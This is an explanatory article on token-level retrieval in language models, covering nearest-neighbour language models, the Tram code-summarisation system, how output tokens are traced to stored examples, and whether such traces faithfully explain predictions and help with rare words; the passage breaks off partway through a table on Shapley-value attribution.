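# Token-level retrieval in language models: tracing outputs to stored examples and predicting rare words

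## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

Token-level retrieval adds a searchable memory to a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Before writing each piece, the system searches a large store of past examples for those most like the text so far, and uses what came next in them to adjust its choice. *Tram* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to summarise source code, writing an English sentence about what a piece of a program does. In one example, the summary is "evaluates the cos of an interval". For the third word, the search returns "cos, tangent, sin, hyperbolic" and other words, of which "cos" is the correct one.

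Ye and colleagues claim that their system is more interpretable than its rivals, because a reader can inspect what the search found at each step, and that it produces more rare words. These claims are separate, though the "cos" example appears to support both and so makes them easy to confuse. A system could keep a perfect record of its sources and still do badly on rare words, or get rare words right even if the displayed list had little to do with its output. Testing the first claim requires comparing the list with whatever produced the output, while testing the second requires measuring how the system does on many words of known frequency, with and without the search.

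### What a language model computes

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, depending on the vocabulary. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, the design that most later work on token-level retrieval follows. The paper used a vocabulary of about 250,000 whole words for one corpus and a vocabulary of 29,000 subwords, which include both words and fragments of words, for the others.

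A result about rare tokens does not necessarily hold for rare words, because subword tokenization can split a rare word into fairly common tokens. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) gives the surname Haysom as an example. The translation system split it into "Hay" and "som". The search found "Hay" in Hayes and Haydn and "som" in Grissom and Folsom, so the system wrote a name that appeared nowhere in its stored examples.

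The context is the text before the token being predicted. The model turns it into a fixed-length list of numbers called the context vector (1,024 numbers in the 2019 model). Contexts with similar continuations tend to get similar vectors. The model uses the context vector to compute the next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability.

A language model is trained to predict the next token in real text. At each position, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, called the target token.

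The usual score for such predictions is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the target tokens. If a model gives three successive target tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4. A lower perplexity is better. The average covers every token in the text, and most of them are common, so perplexity can improve while predictions of rare tokens get worse.

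### Why a stored example might help

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) assembled WikiText-103, a corpus of 103 million words from Wikipedia that much of this research uses. They dropped every word that occurred fewer than three times, which left 267,735 distinct words. The dropped words made up 0.4% of the text, and each occurred at most twice, so there must have been roughly 200,000 of them or more. That means something like half of the distinct words in the corpus occur only once or twice.

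This is difficult for a model that learns by small adjustments to its weights. A token that occurs three times is the target of only three predictions in each pass through the corpus. Because all tokens share the same weights, adjustments made for other tokens can undo what the model learns from those three. Stored examples don't depend on this slow accumulation, because a single occurrence is enough to record both the context and the token that followed it.

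Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, connect this to complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly records particular experiences while the neocortex slowly extracts general patterns, and the records can fill in where the patterns are weak. Liu and Kim treat the store of examples as a stand-in for the hippocampus and the trained network as a stand-in for the neocortex. The analogy gives a reason to expect help with rare words, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find the right record.

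Khandelwal and colleagues offered a more specific argument in the 2019 paper. An English speaker who can't name a single Dickens novel can still tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should be followed by much the same words. Recognising that two contexts are alike may therefore be easier than knowing what follows them. If so, a model could use its context vectors to find similar contexts in stored text and take the continuation from there.

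They also tested whether the network could memorise the text itself. They trained a copy without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. The copy learned its training text perfectly, so the network had room to memorise it all, but its perplexity on unseen text was 28.59, against 17.96 for the normal model. Adding the copy's predictions to the normal model's hardly helped on new text, improving perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 when predictions from stored examples were added instead.

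The argument has a weakness with rare words, because the search relies on context vectors from the same trained network. If the network represents a rare token's contexts poorly, the search may miss the right example even when it is in the store. Entries for common tokens also far outnumber those for rare ones. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token has one entry for each time it occurs in the stored text, so a token that occurs five times in WikiText-103 has five entries among more than 100 million.

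### From copying recent words to searching a whole corpus

The hope of predicting rare words better predates the nearest-neighbour model and began with systems that copied words from earlier in the same document. Merity and colleagues observed that a person's name is often easy to predict two paragraphs after it is introduced, yet the networks of the time struggled to do so. They added a pointer, a component that scores each of the last 100 words and can put probability on repeating one of them. A learned gate divides the probability between the pointer and the network's ordinary prediction.

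On the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of newspaper text, this lowered perplexity to 70.9, from 80.6 for the comparable network without a pointer. Merity and colleagues then sorted the words by frequency and found that the gain was larger for rarer words. In one case the pointer reached back 65 words to recover the surname Rosenthal, which occurs three times in the training text. This is evidence about rare words, but only those that had just appeared in the same article.

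*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) does something similar without extra training. Its cache stores each context vector with the word that followed it, and compares the current vector with the stored ones. The method exploits repetition within documents. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers, about 750 times its share of Wikipedia as a whole (0.0037%). The cache can also predict a word outside the model's vocabulary after it has appeared once.

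One of their tests shows that this kind of memory helps when it holds the answer but can do harm otherwise. The task in the LAMBADA dataset is to predict the last word of a short passage from a novel. In the development set, where more than 83% of the passages contain the answer, the cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In the control set, where only 14% do, perplexity rose from 94 to 129.

A year later, *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the memory to every word the system had read so far, using a fast approximate search to find the most similar contexts among millions. The larger memory was meant to help predict rare and unknown words. A model trained on news from 2007 had a perplexity of 268.8 on news from 2011. A cache of recent words lowered this to 265.2, and the unbounded cache lowered it to 214.3. The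 comparison somewhat favors the unbounded cache because the news sentences were shuffled, so recent text was little help in predicting the next words. The figures also cover all words together, so they don't measure how much of the gain came from rare ones.

The 2019 model of Khandelwal and colleagues kept the stored pairs and the search but filled the memory with the training corpus instead of the text being read. By then most language models were Transformers, a network design that can already copy recent words, so a cache of recent text helped less. On WikiText-103, such a cache lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 18.27, while searching the training corpus lowered it to 16.12.

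The claim about rare words also took its current form here, but the evidence for it was weaker than the perplexity result. Khandelwal and colleagues read through cases in which the stored examples had done much better than the model alone, and found that these typically involved rare patterns: facts, names and near-duplicate sentences. In one case, the target is "honour", following a passage about Anzac Day that breaks off where people gather "to". The stored examples gave "honour" a probability of 0.995, compared with 0.025 from the model alone. In another case, the target is "development". Both targets are ordinary words that follow unusual passages.

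Nishida and colleagues centered their study on the distinction between rare contexts and rare target tokens. On WikiText-103, they found only weak correlations between the frequencies of the two, from −0.12 to −0.012. They also found that retrieval made predictions of rare target tokens worse. By contrast, Ye and colleagues counted more correct rare tokens in Tram's summaries, and Liu and Kim found that retrieval helped on grammar tests containing rare words.

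### Looking up tokens and fetching documents

Token-level retrieval differs from the better-known method, usually called retrieval-augmented generation. In that method, the system searches for whole passages, typically once per question, and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model then writes its answer as it would after reading any other text.

Token-level retrieval acts on the model's output. The search happens at every step, each stored example supplies a single next token, and the result goes straight into the next-token probabilities. Khandelwal and colleagues stress in the translation paper that their model needs neither further training nor the retrieved examples as input. A fetched document shows what the model could read, but not which words of the answer depended on it. A token lookup leaves a separate list of retrieved examples for every token,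 with a probability for each example.

Ye and colleagues had a more practical reason for working with tokens. Earlier retrieval systems for code summaries found the most similar piece of code and added it, often with its summary, to the input. But code that looks similar can do something quite different, and Ye and colleagues argue that such mismatches especially hurt the prediction of low-frequency tokens. The two methods can still be combined: adding retrieval of whole code snippets to Tram slightly raised its score on a Java dataset, from 48.32 to 48.58 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary.

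### Explanations that convince and explanations that are true

The interpretability claim came from work on classifiers, which assign labels to images and other inputs. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched the training data for the examples that a network had processed most like a new input, and offered them as an explanation of the input's label. They credit the basic idea of explanation by example to earlier work by Caruana and colleagues. The idea is appealing because people can understand a training image more easily than a thousand numbers inside a network.

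Khandelwal and colleagues applied the claim to text in the 2020 translation paper. They call such methods interpretable "because the data used to make the prediction can be directly inspected". Their evidence is a set of examples. In one, all the retrieved contexts lead to the word "military", and several concern civilian control of the armed forces. They produced these examples without the translation model's own predictions, which the full system combines with those from the stored contexts.

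Whether a list like this explains anything depends on what one wants from an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. Such an explanation may be worse than none.

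Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore measures only its plausibility. An explanation can even help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, though none of the highlights would show how the model reasoned. They also warn against accepting designers' claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" without verifying them. They would judge faithfulness by degree because they doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful.

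The problem persists. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models write of their own answers, cites findings that these explanations often persuade people even when the answer is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and indirect tests can give different results across tasks and models.

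Token-level retrieval has an advantage over a model's written explanation of its own output, because the stored examples enter the calculation and their contribution can be read directly as a number. But a convincing list of retrieved items can still mislead. "Cos, tangent, sin, hyperbolic" looks like a good reason for writing "cos", but it would look just as good if the model had been going to write "cos" without retrieval.

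In Tram's human evaluation, eight graduate students rated summaries of 100 Java and 100 Python samples for similarity to the human-written summary, relevance to the code, and fluency. They were not asked about the retrieved lists, and the evidence for Tram's interpretability is a few printed examples.

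## How stored tokens are retrieved and mixed into a prediction

The base model is the trained language model without retrieval. Token-level retrieval does not change the base model's weights. It adds a datastore, which the system builds once, and a lookup, which runs before every new token. The steps below follow the 2019 design of Khandelwal and colleagues. Later researchers have kept much of it. Nishida and colleagues in 2025 and Liu and Kim in 2026 took the stored vectors from the same layer, measured distance in the same way and used the same mixing weight.

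### Building the datastore

The base model reads through a corpus once. At each position it computes the context vector, just as it would when predicting, and the system saves this vector together with the token that actually came next. The vector is the key and the token is the value. The datastore is therefore a set of pairs

(uᵢ, tᵢ), with uᵢ = f(cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the i-th context in the corpus, f is the function that turns a context into a vector, and tᵢ is the token that followed.

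For WikiText-103 this gives 103 million pairs. Each key reflects at least 1,536 tokens of preceding text, so two places in the corpus can share their last few words and still have quite different keys. The pass takes only a fraction of the compute of one training epoch (a single round of training on the same text) because the model processes the text without updating its weights.

The corpus can be the base model's training text or text it was not trained on. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia can search a datastore of novels or laws, as long as the same model computed the keys.

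### From neighbours to probabilities

To predict a token, the base model turns the current text x into a query vector, q = f(x), in the same way that it produced the keys. The system then finds the k stored pairs whose keys are closest to the query. These pairs are called the neighbours. Khandelwal and colleagues measure closeness by squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of the query and the key.

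Each neighbour gets a weight that falls as its distance grows. If dᵢ is the distance of the i-th neighbour, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … + exp(−dₖ)]

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The weights depend only on differences between distances. A neighbour one unit farther away than another gets about 2.7 times less weight, and a neighbour ten units farther away gets about 22,000 times less.

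Several neighbours may hold the same token, so the system adds up their weights. The retrieval distribution R gives each token y the probability

R(y) = the sum of wᵢ over all neighbours with tᵢ = y

*Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) describes this as a vote in which each neighbour counts towards its own token, weighted by distance. A token that no neighbour holds gets zero probability.

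Finally, the system mixes R with the base model's own distribution B:

P(y) = λR(y) + (1 − λ)B(y)

The mixing weight λ ranges from 0, where the prediction comes only from the base model, to 1, where it comes only from retrieval. Even at 1, the system still needs the base model to produce the query.

Suppose a system is summarising a piece of code and has written "evaluates the". It retrieves three neighbours:

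| Neighbour's token | Distance | exp(−distance) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| sin | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| cos | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The two "cos" entries together give that token a retrieval probability of 0.755, and "sin" gets 0.245. Now let the base model prefer "sin", with a probability of 0.30 against 0.10 for "cos". With λ = 0.5, the final probabilities are

cos: 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.428
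sin: 0.5 × 0.245 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.272

so retrieval has changed the choice from "sin" to "cos". With λ = 0.25 it would not have done so, because "sin" would still lead by 0.286 to 0.264. The change happens at a λ of about 0.28. The same neighbours can therefore decide the output or merely nudge it, depending on a number that someone fixed in advance.

Retrieval distributions range from extremely concentrated to nearly flat. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the text describes an early New Zealand rugby team that had "a significant impact on the". The system retrieved 1,024 neighbours, but one sentence about the same team's captain received 0.998 of the weight. The next neighbour listed, about a club called Glebe, received 0.00012. In another example, about a species of mushroom, the top neighbours had weights of 0.031, 0.029, 0.028 and 0.018, each for a different word.

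Mixing can raise the target token's probability by a much larger factor than it can lower it. Nishida and colleagues point out that mixing raises this probability exactly when R is larger than B for that token, whatever the value of λ. If the target is missing from the neighbours, its probability is multiplied by 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.25 it falls by a quarter, which is the largest possible loss. In the Anzac Day passage, the probability of "honour" rises from 0.025 to 0.25 × 0.995 + 0.75 × 0.025, or about 0.27. Because perplexity is based on the average log probability, this gain offsets the losses from about eight cases where the target is missing from the neighbours.

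Mixing in the retrieval distribution can improve predictions on average while making them worse for most tokens, and in practice it does. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) compared the retrieval distribution with the base model's distribution at every token of the WikiText-103 validation set. The retrieval distribution gave the target at least as much probability as the base model for only 39% of tokens, so mixing made the prediction worse for the other 61%.

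The calculation resembles the base model's last step, in which the model scores each token in its vocabulary by how well that token's single vector matches the context vector. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, treat the datastore as a second output layer with one vector for each occurrence of a token in the corpus. In their experiments, this layer was about 5,000 times as large as the ordinary one.

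### The choice of key, k and λ

A Transformer computes many vectors for each context, and any of them could serve as the key. Each layer first applies self-attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network, which transforms the result at each position separately. Khandelwal and colleagues tried several vectors from the final layer, with and without layer normalisation, a step that rescales a vector's values to a standard range. They tuned λ separately for each choice of key.

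| Key, taken from the final layer | Perplexity on the WikiText-103 validation set |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.96 |
| Input to self-attention, normalised | 16.76 |
| Input to the feed-forward network, not normalised | 17.06 |
| Input to the feed-forward network, normalised | 16.06 |
| Output of the layer, normalised | 17.01 |

Every choice of key helped, but the normalised input to the feed-forward network gave about twice the improvement of the layer's output. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that self-attention contributes more to representing the text, while the feed-forward network contributes more to predicting the next token. The perplexities don't prove this explanation, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained their own model with a subword vocabulary. Its perplexity was 21.75 without retrieval, 20.73 with keys from after the feed-forward network and 19.17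 with keys from before it.

Results were less sensitive to the number of neighbours, k. Perplexity kept falling as k rose to 1,024, but k = 8 was enough to beat all previously published results on WikiText-103. This makes sense because the weights fall exponentially with distance, so distant neighbours add little. They can still matter when they supply a token that would otherwise have a retrieval probability of zero.

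The best λ depends on how well the base model already predicts the kind of text. When the datastore held the base model's own training text, 0.25 worked best. Khandelwal et al. also tested a model trained on Wikipedia on text from books, where its perplexity was 34.84. Adding a datastore made from other books lowered this to 20.47. The best λ was then 0.65, so retrieval counted for nearly twice as much as the base model. He et al. tested a model trained on news on European legal text. The best λ was 0.9, and retrieval lowered perplexity from about 106 to below 13.

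Retrieval gets much of the benefit of training on the new text without changing any weights, but it isn't a full substitute. In the first experiment, a model trained on books reached a perplexity of 11.89. In the second, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the legal text reached 8.61.

The 2019 formula has no temperature. Khandelwal and colleagues introduced one in their 2020 translation system, where it divides each distance before the exponential:

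wᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, which keeps the system from putting nearly all the probability on a single neighbour. In the toy case, T = 10 lowers the probability of "cos" from 0.755 to 0.668. As T grows further, the distances stop mattering and the probability approaches two in three, the share of neighbours that store "cos". Xu and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 happened to be nearly optimal for the original system, but in some of their other setups it made perplexity as much as 3.7% worse than the best temperature did. Nishida and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000 and settled on 10.

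### The original perplexity results

With these choices, the 2019 system reached a perplexity of 16.12 on the WikiText-103 test set, compared with 18.65 for the base model and 17.40 for the best earlier result in Khandelwal and colleagues' comparison. Also adding a cache of recent text lowered perplexity to 15.79. To check that Wikipedia wasn't unusually well suited to the method, they repeated the experiment on books with a datastore of the model's own training text, and perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89.

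Another of their experiments tested whether searching a large corpus could replace training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59 on held-out articles, and the same architecture trained on about 3 billion tokens reached 15.17. When the first model searched a datastore of those 3 billion tokens, it reached 13.73. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough for it to outperform the model trained on all 3 billion.

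These results reflect the models of the time. The base model had 247 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and may have been too small to absorb 3 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues tested base models from 82 million to 774 million parameters and found that retrieval helped the smaller, weaker ones more.

### Searching a hundred million keys

An exact search compares the query with every key. For WikiText-103, that means processing 103 million vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or about 100 billion numbers, for each predicted token. Khandelwal and colleagues instead used Faiss, an open-source search library from Meta, as did the teams behind Tram and the 2025 and 2026 studies. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Faiss Library* that in spaces with many dimensions, the known exact methods are no faster than comparing the query with every key. Large systems therefore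 use approximate search, which usually finds most of the true nearest neighbours.

One technique is the inverted file. Before any search, an algorithm called k-means groups the keys into clusters of nearby vectors and computes the centre of each cluster. When a query arrives, the system finds the closest centres and searches only their clusters. With N keys in K clusters of equal size, of which it searches P, the number of comparisons is

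K + P × N / K

Khandelwal and colleagues searched 32 of 4,096 clusters, which took about 809,000 comparisons, less than 1% of the number of keys. By this formula, the ideal number of clusters was about 57,000, which would have needed only 115,000 comparisons. But Douze and colleagues caution that a system with more clusters also has to search more of them to stay equally accurate, and that clusters of unequal size increase the work.

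The other technique, product quantization, makes the keys smaller. Nishida and colleagues' keys have 1,600 numbers each. Their system cuts each key into 64 pieces of 25 numbers and uses k-means to learn 256 typical versions of each piece. The datastore records only which typical version is closest to each piece. One byte can distinguish 256 possibilities, so a key takes up 64 bytes instead of the 3,200 it would need at two bytes per number. When Faiss combines product quantization with clustering, it stores the difference between a key and the centre of its cluster, which it can encode more precisely than the key itself.

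Compression also speeds up the comparisons. The system first computes the distance from each piece of the query to each of the 256 typical pieces. It then gets the distance to any stored key by looking up 64 of these numbers and adding them. The query isn't compressed, so all of the error comes from compressing the keys.

The approximations can make the system miss a true neighbour in a cluster it doesn't search, and they make the distances to the neighbours it does find slightly wrong. The distance errors matter because the weights depend exponentially on distance, so an error of one unit changes a neighbour's weight by a factor of 2.7. On WikiText-103, Khandelwal and colleagues kept the approximate search but recalculated the neighbours' distances from the full keys, which improved validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. Junxian He and colleagues skipped this step and got a test perplexity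 of 16.65 instead of 16.12, losing about a fifth of the improvement from retrieval. Nishida and colleagues found that the compression errors are larger for rare tokens.

However, more precise retrieval can make predictions slightly worse. When Xu and colleagues made both the search and the distances exact, perplexity was about 2.6% worse than with the approximate version. They suspect that the approximation errors act as useful noise that keeps the system from following the stored text too closely.

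### Memory and speed

Stored at two bytes per number, the full keys for WikiText-103 take about 200 GB, while the 64-byte versions need less than 7 GB. The size of the full keys grows with both the length of the corpus and the width of the model. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, put a datastore of 5 billion tokens at 40 terabytes. This matches keys of 4,096 numbers, the width of the 7-billion-parameter models they used, at two bytes per number.

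Building the index is comparatively cheap. Once they had saved the keys, Khandelwal and colleagues needed about two hours on a single processor for all 103 million. The search is the expensive part because it happens again for every token. He and colleagues measured how fast a system could score WikiText-103 using one graphics card and 32 processor cores:

| System | Tokens per second | Test perplexity |
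|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 3,847 | 18.66 |
| With retrieval, compressed keys | 277 | 16.65 |
| With retrieval, exact distances from full keys on disk | fewer than 1 | 16.12 |

Retrieving 1,024 neighbours took no longer than retrieving 8, so almost all of the time goes into searching for neighbours rather than adding up their weights. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that generating translations became about a hundred times slower with billions of stored entries.

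He and colleagues then tried to recover some of the lost speed. They trained a small network to decide when to skip the search, merged neighbouring entries that held the same token, and shortened the keys from 1,024 numbers to 512 with principal component analysis, which drops the directions in which vectors vary least. Shortening the keys helped most, making the system 3.6 times faster and slightly improving perplexity, from 16.65 to 16.40. With all three changes, the system processed 1,835 tokens per second, still less than half the base model's speed, at a perplexity of 16.67.

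Retrieval is still slow with newer models. Even after Wei and colleagues shortened the keys from 4,096 numbers to 256, retrieval from a 5-billion-token datastore produced tokens six times more slowly than their alternative, a network that learns to imitate the retrieval distribution. The network is faster because it doesn't search the datastore, but this means it returns no neighbours to inspect.

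### Retrieval in Tram

Tram's next token depends on the program it is summarising and the words written so far, so a key has to represent both. Khandelwal and colleagues had faced the same problem in translation, and took their keys from the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, after it had used information from the whole foreign sentence. Their values were tokens of the translation only. Retrieving 64 neighbours per token in this way raised a strong German-English system from 37.59 to 39.08 BLEU.

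Ye and colleagues put information about the code into the key more directly. Their base model has two encoders, networks that turn an input into vectors. One processes the code as a sequence of tokens, and the other processes its abstract syntax tree, which records grammatical structure, such as which expressions belong to which loop. As the decoder generates each word of the summary, it computes attention weights that show how much it draws on each code token and tree node.

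Tram reuses these attention weights to build the key. If the code tokens have vectors h₁, h₂, … and attention weights α₁, α₂, …, and the tree nodes have vectors r₁, r₂, … and attention weights β₁, β₂, …, Tram computes two averages:

H = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …
S = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + …

It concatenates H, S and the decoder's own vector and scales the result to length 1. It builds the query the same way, so a stored example is close to the query when the summaries so far are similar and the decoder was drawing on similar parts of similar code.

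Tram measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The weight of a neighbour with similarity sᵢ is proportional to exp(T × sᵢ). Tram multiplies the similarity by the temperature T, so a higher T makes the distribution sharper, the opposite of its effect in the translation system. A multiplier is necessary because cosine similarities lie close together. Without it, neighbours with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 would have weights only about 10% apart, whereas with T = 50 the first would have almost 150 times the weight of the second.

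Ye and colleagues preferred cosine similarity to squared distance after preliminary experiments. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2sᵢ, where sᵢ is the cosine similarity, so both measures rank the neighbours identically. Any real difference must have come from scaling the vectors or from the temperature.

Tram retrieves 16 neighbours by comparing the query with every stored key at full precision, so it avoids the errors of approximate search. This is practical because its datastores are small. The Java training set has 69,708 summaries of about 18 tokens each, which makes roughly 1.2 million entries, about 1% of the number for WikiText-103.

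Ye and colleagues tested the system on four datasets, two of them in Python, and also ran a version whose keys contained only the decoder's vector. The scores are in BLEU, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Base model | Tram, decoder vector only | Full Tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 46.84 | 47.85 | 48.32 |
| Python, first dataset | 34.20 | 35.37 | 35.97 |
| C | 17.82 | 21.27 | 21.48 |
| Python, second dataset | 34.85 | 36.41 | 36.73 |

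The extra code vectors helped on every dataset, by 0.21 to 0.60 points, but most of the improvement came from the plain lookup. On the C dataset, the plain lookup accounts for 3.45 of the 3.66 points. This makes sense because the decoder has already used the code when it produces its vector, so even the simpler keys contain some information about the program.

Ye and colleagues highlight Tram's gains over CODESCRIBE, the best earlier system, of 1.39 points for Java and 1.53 for Python. Tram's gains over its own base model, which is the fairer test of what retrieval adds, are slightly larger, at 1.48 and 1.77 points. Tram also beat a version of the base model that retrieved whole pieces of similar code, by 2.05 points on the C dataset and 1.47 on the second Python dataset. Token-level retrieval helped less when Ye and colleagues added it to CodeT5 and UniXcoder, two models already trained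 on large collections of code, with gains of between 0.56 and 1.38 points.

The best λ was 0.5 for Java and 0.6 for Python, about twice the value that worked for WikiText-103 when retrieving from the base model's own training text. The scoring metric is probably part of the reason. Perplexity rises sharply when retrieval misses a target token, and with λ = 1 a single miss would make it infinite. BLEU only counts overlapping words, and Tram scored higher on it with retrieval alone than with the base model alone.

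In an example from Ye and colleagues, the human-written summary is "start a source file within a compilation unit". Retrieval alone produced "start file within a compilation unit unit", which scores 48.78. The base model produced "start the source file within the unit", which is better English but scores only 33.17.

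## How an output token is traced to stored examples

The final probability of a token is a sum, so it splits exactly into parts. Writing out the retrieval distribution neighbour by neighbour gives

P(y) = (1 − λ)B(y) + λw₁ + λw₂ + …

where the weights w₁, w₂, … belong to the neighbours that hold the token y. The first term is the base model's part. Each of the other terms comes from one stored example. The list of these neighbours, with the probability that each one contributed, is the token's trace. It requires no estimation, because the system has already computed every term in order to choose the token.

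The retrieval share is the fraction of the final probability that comes from the neighbours:

retrieval share = λR(y) / P(y)

It is 0 when no neighbour holds the token, and 1 when the base model gives the token no probability at all.

Khandelwal and colleagues give an example that is easy to work through. The text describes a singer who made her operatic debut as Micaela "in Bizet's", and the target token is "Carmen". The retrieval distribution gives "Carmen" 0.624 and the base model gives it 0.167. They print three of the 1,024 neighbours. With λ = 0.25, the best value for WikiText-103, the parts are:

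| Source | Next token | Weight | Contribution to "Carmen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about new operas that Mahler staged | Carmen | 0.356 | 0.089 |
| Sentence about a piano piece on themes by Bizet | opera | 0.094 | 0 |
| Sentence about London opera premieres | Carmen | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| The other 1,021 neighbours | various | 0.482 | 0.050 |
| Base model | | | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 0.281 |

The retrieval share is 0.156 / 0.281, or 55%. The Mahler sentence alone accounts for 32% of the final probability. The neighbours missing from the printed example account for 18%, so a display limited to a few top neighbours can leave out much of the trace.

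### Share and the effect of removal

The Mahler sentence contributed 0.089, but "Carmen" would not lose 0.089 without it. If someone deletes that entry, the remaining weights must again add up to 1, so the system divides each of them by 1 − 0.356 = 0.644. The other "Carmen" neighbours had a combined weight of 0.268, which becomes 0.416. The final probability is then

0.25 × 0.416 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.229

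which is a drop of 0.052. This ignores the next-closest entry, which would move up into the list of 1,024. That entry can't weigh more than the weakest neighbour already there, so it would change the result by about 0.0001 at most.

In general, deleting a neighbour that has weight w and holds the token lowers the token's final probability by

λw × (1 − R) / (1 − w)

where R is the token's retrieval probability before the deletion. If no other neighbour holds the token, R equals w and the drop equals the neighbour's whole contribution. If every neighbour holds the token, R is 1 and the drop is zero, however large the contribution was. The more the other neighbours agree, the less difference any single one makes.

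Neighbours that hold other tokens also affect the output token's probability. The "opera" neighbour adds nothing to the probability of "Carmen", yet deleting it would raise that probability from 0.281 to 0.297, because its weight would be redistributed among the remaining neighbours.

Switching off retrieval altogether lowers the probability of "Carmen" from 0.281 to 0.167, a loss of 41%, although the retrieval share was 55%. The loss is smaller than the share because the base model's weight rises from 0.75 to 1. A token can have a positive retrieval share even when retrieval made it less likely. If R is 0.2, B is 0.4 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.35 and the retrieval share is 14%, but the base model alone would have given the token 0.40.

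The shares are therefore an exact account of the calculation, but finding out what the system would have done without a particular entry requires a second calculation.

### What a user sees

In the rugby example described earlier, the target is "development". The retrieval distribution gives it a probability of 0.998, and the base model gives it 0.124. With λ = 0.25, the final probability is 0.343, and retrieval contributes 73% of it. Nearly all of that contribution comes from one sentence about the team's captain, in which "development" follows the words "had a lasting impact on the".

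This example shows the stored passages, the token that followed each one, and their weights. A reader can use these to check that the main source concerns the same team. Other passages ending in "impact on the" received almost no weight, so the match depended on more than the last three words.

Even so, the printed figures aren't precise enough to calculate how deleting that sentence would change the final probability of "development". Deleting it would multiply the other neighbours' weights by about 500, and the probability could then be anywhere from 0.093 to 0.343, depending on which tokens those neighbours hold.

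Tram's display contains less. One of Ye and colleagues' examples is a C function that sets up communication for SCSI, a standard for connecting storage devices. The human-written summary and Tram's both begin "called by scsi subsystem". At the step that produced "subsystem", the display shows a retrieval probability of 0.90 for that word, 0.04 for "transport", 0.02 for "stack", and less than 0.004 each for "command" and "device".

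The display doesn't show the stored summaries or code, or whether the 0.90 comes from one neighbour or many. It also omits the base model's probability, so the user can't compute the retrieval share. If λ was 0.5, as in the Java experiments, the neighbours contributed 0.45 and the base model between 0 and 0.5, so the retrieval share could be anywhere from 47% to 100%.

The base model's summary is the better evidence that retrieval mattered here. After the same three words, "called by scsi", the base model wrote "netlink" instead of "subsystem".

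Tram could also show the original passage behind each entry. An entry's key and value don't identify its source, but a system that also records the entry's position in the corpus can print the passage, as Khandelwal and colleagues did.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Deleting neighbours one at a time undervalues those that support the same token. If two stored sentences both support "Carmen", deleting either one may barely change the prediction because the other remains. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, addresses this by dividing a joint result among the members of a group. An entry's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that entry is added, taken over every possible order of adding the entries one by one to an empty datastore.

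*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots that answer questions from supplied documents. A user may want to know which words in the documents support a particular name or number in the answer. The method builds a small datastore from those documents alone, with one entry for each token. Each entry's key represents the words before the token, for example those from the start of its sentence.

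For each answer token, the method finds the ten closest entries and computes their Shapley values. In the experiments, a set of entries scores 1 if the closest entry in the set holds the answer token, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the answer token is "220" and the datastore has three entries. From closest to farthest, they hold "220", "199" and "220". The Shapley values are:

| Entry | Token | Shapley value | Effect of deleting only this entry |
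|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 220 | 5/6 | result falls from 1 to 0 |
| Second | 199 | −1/6 | none |
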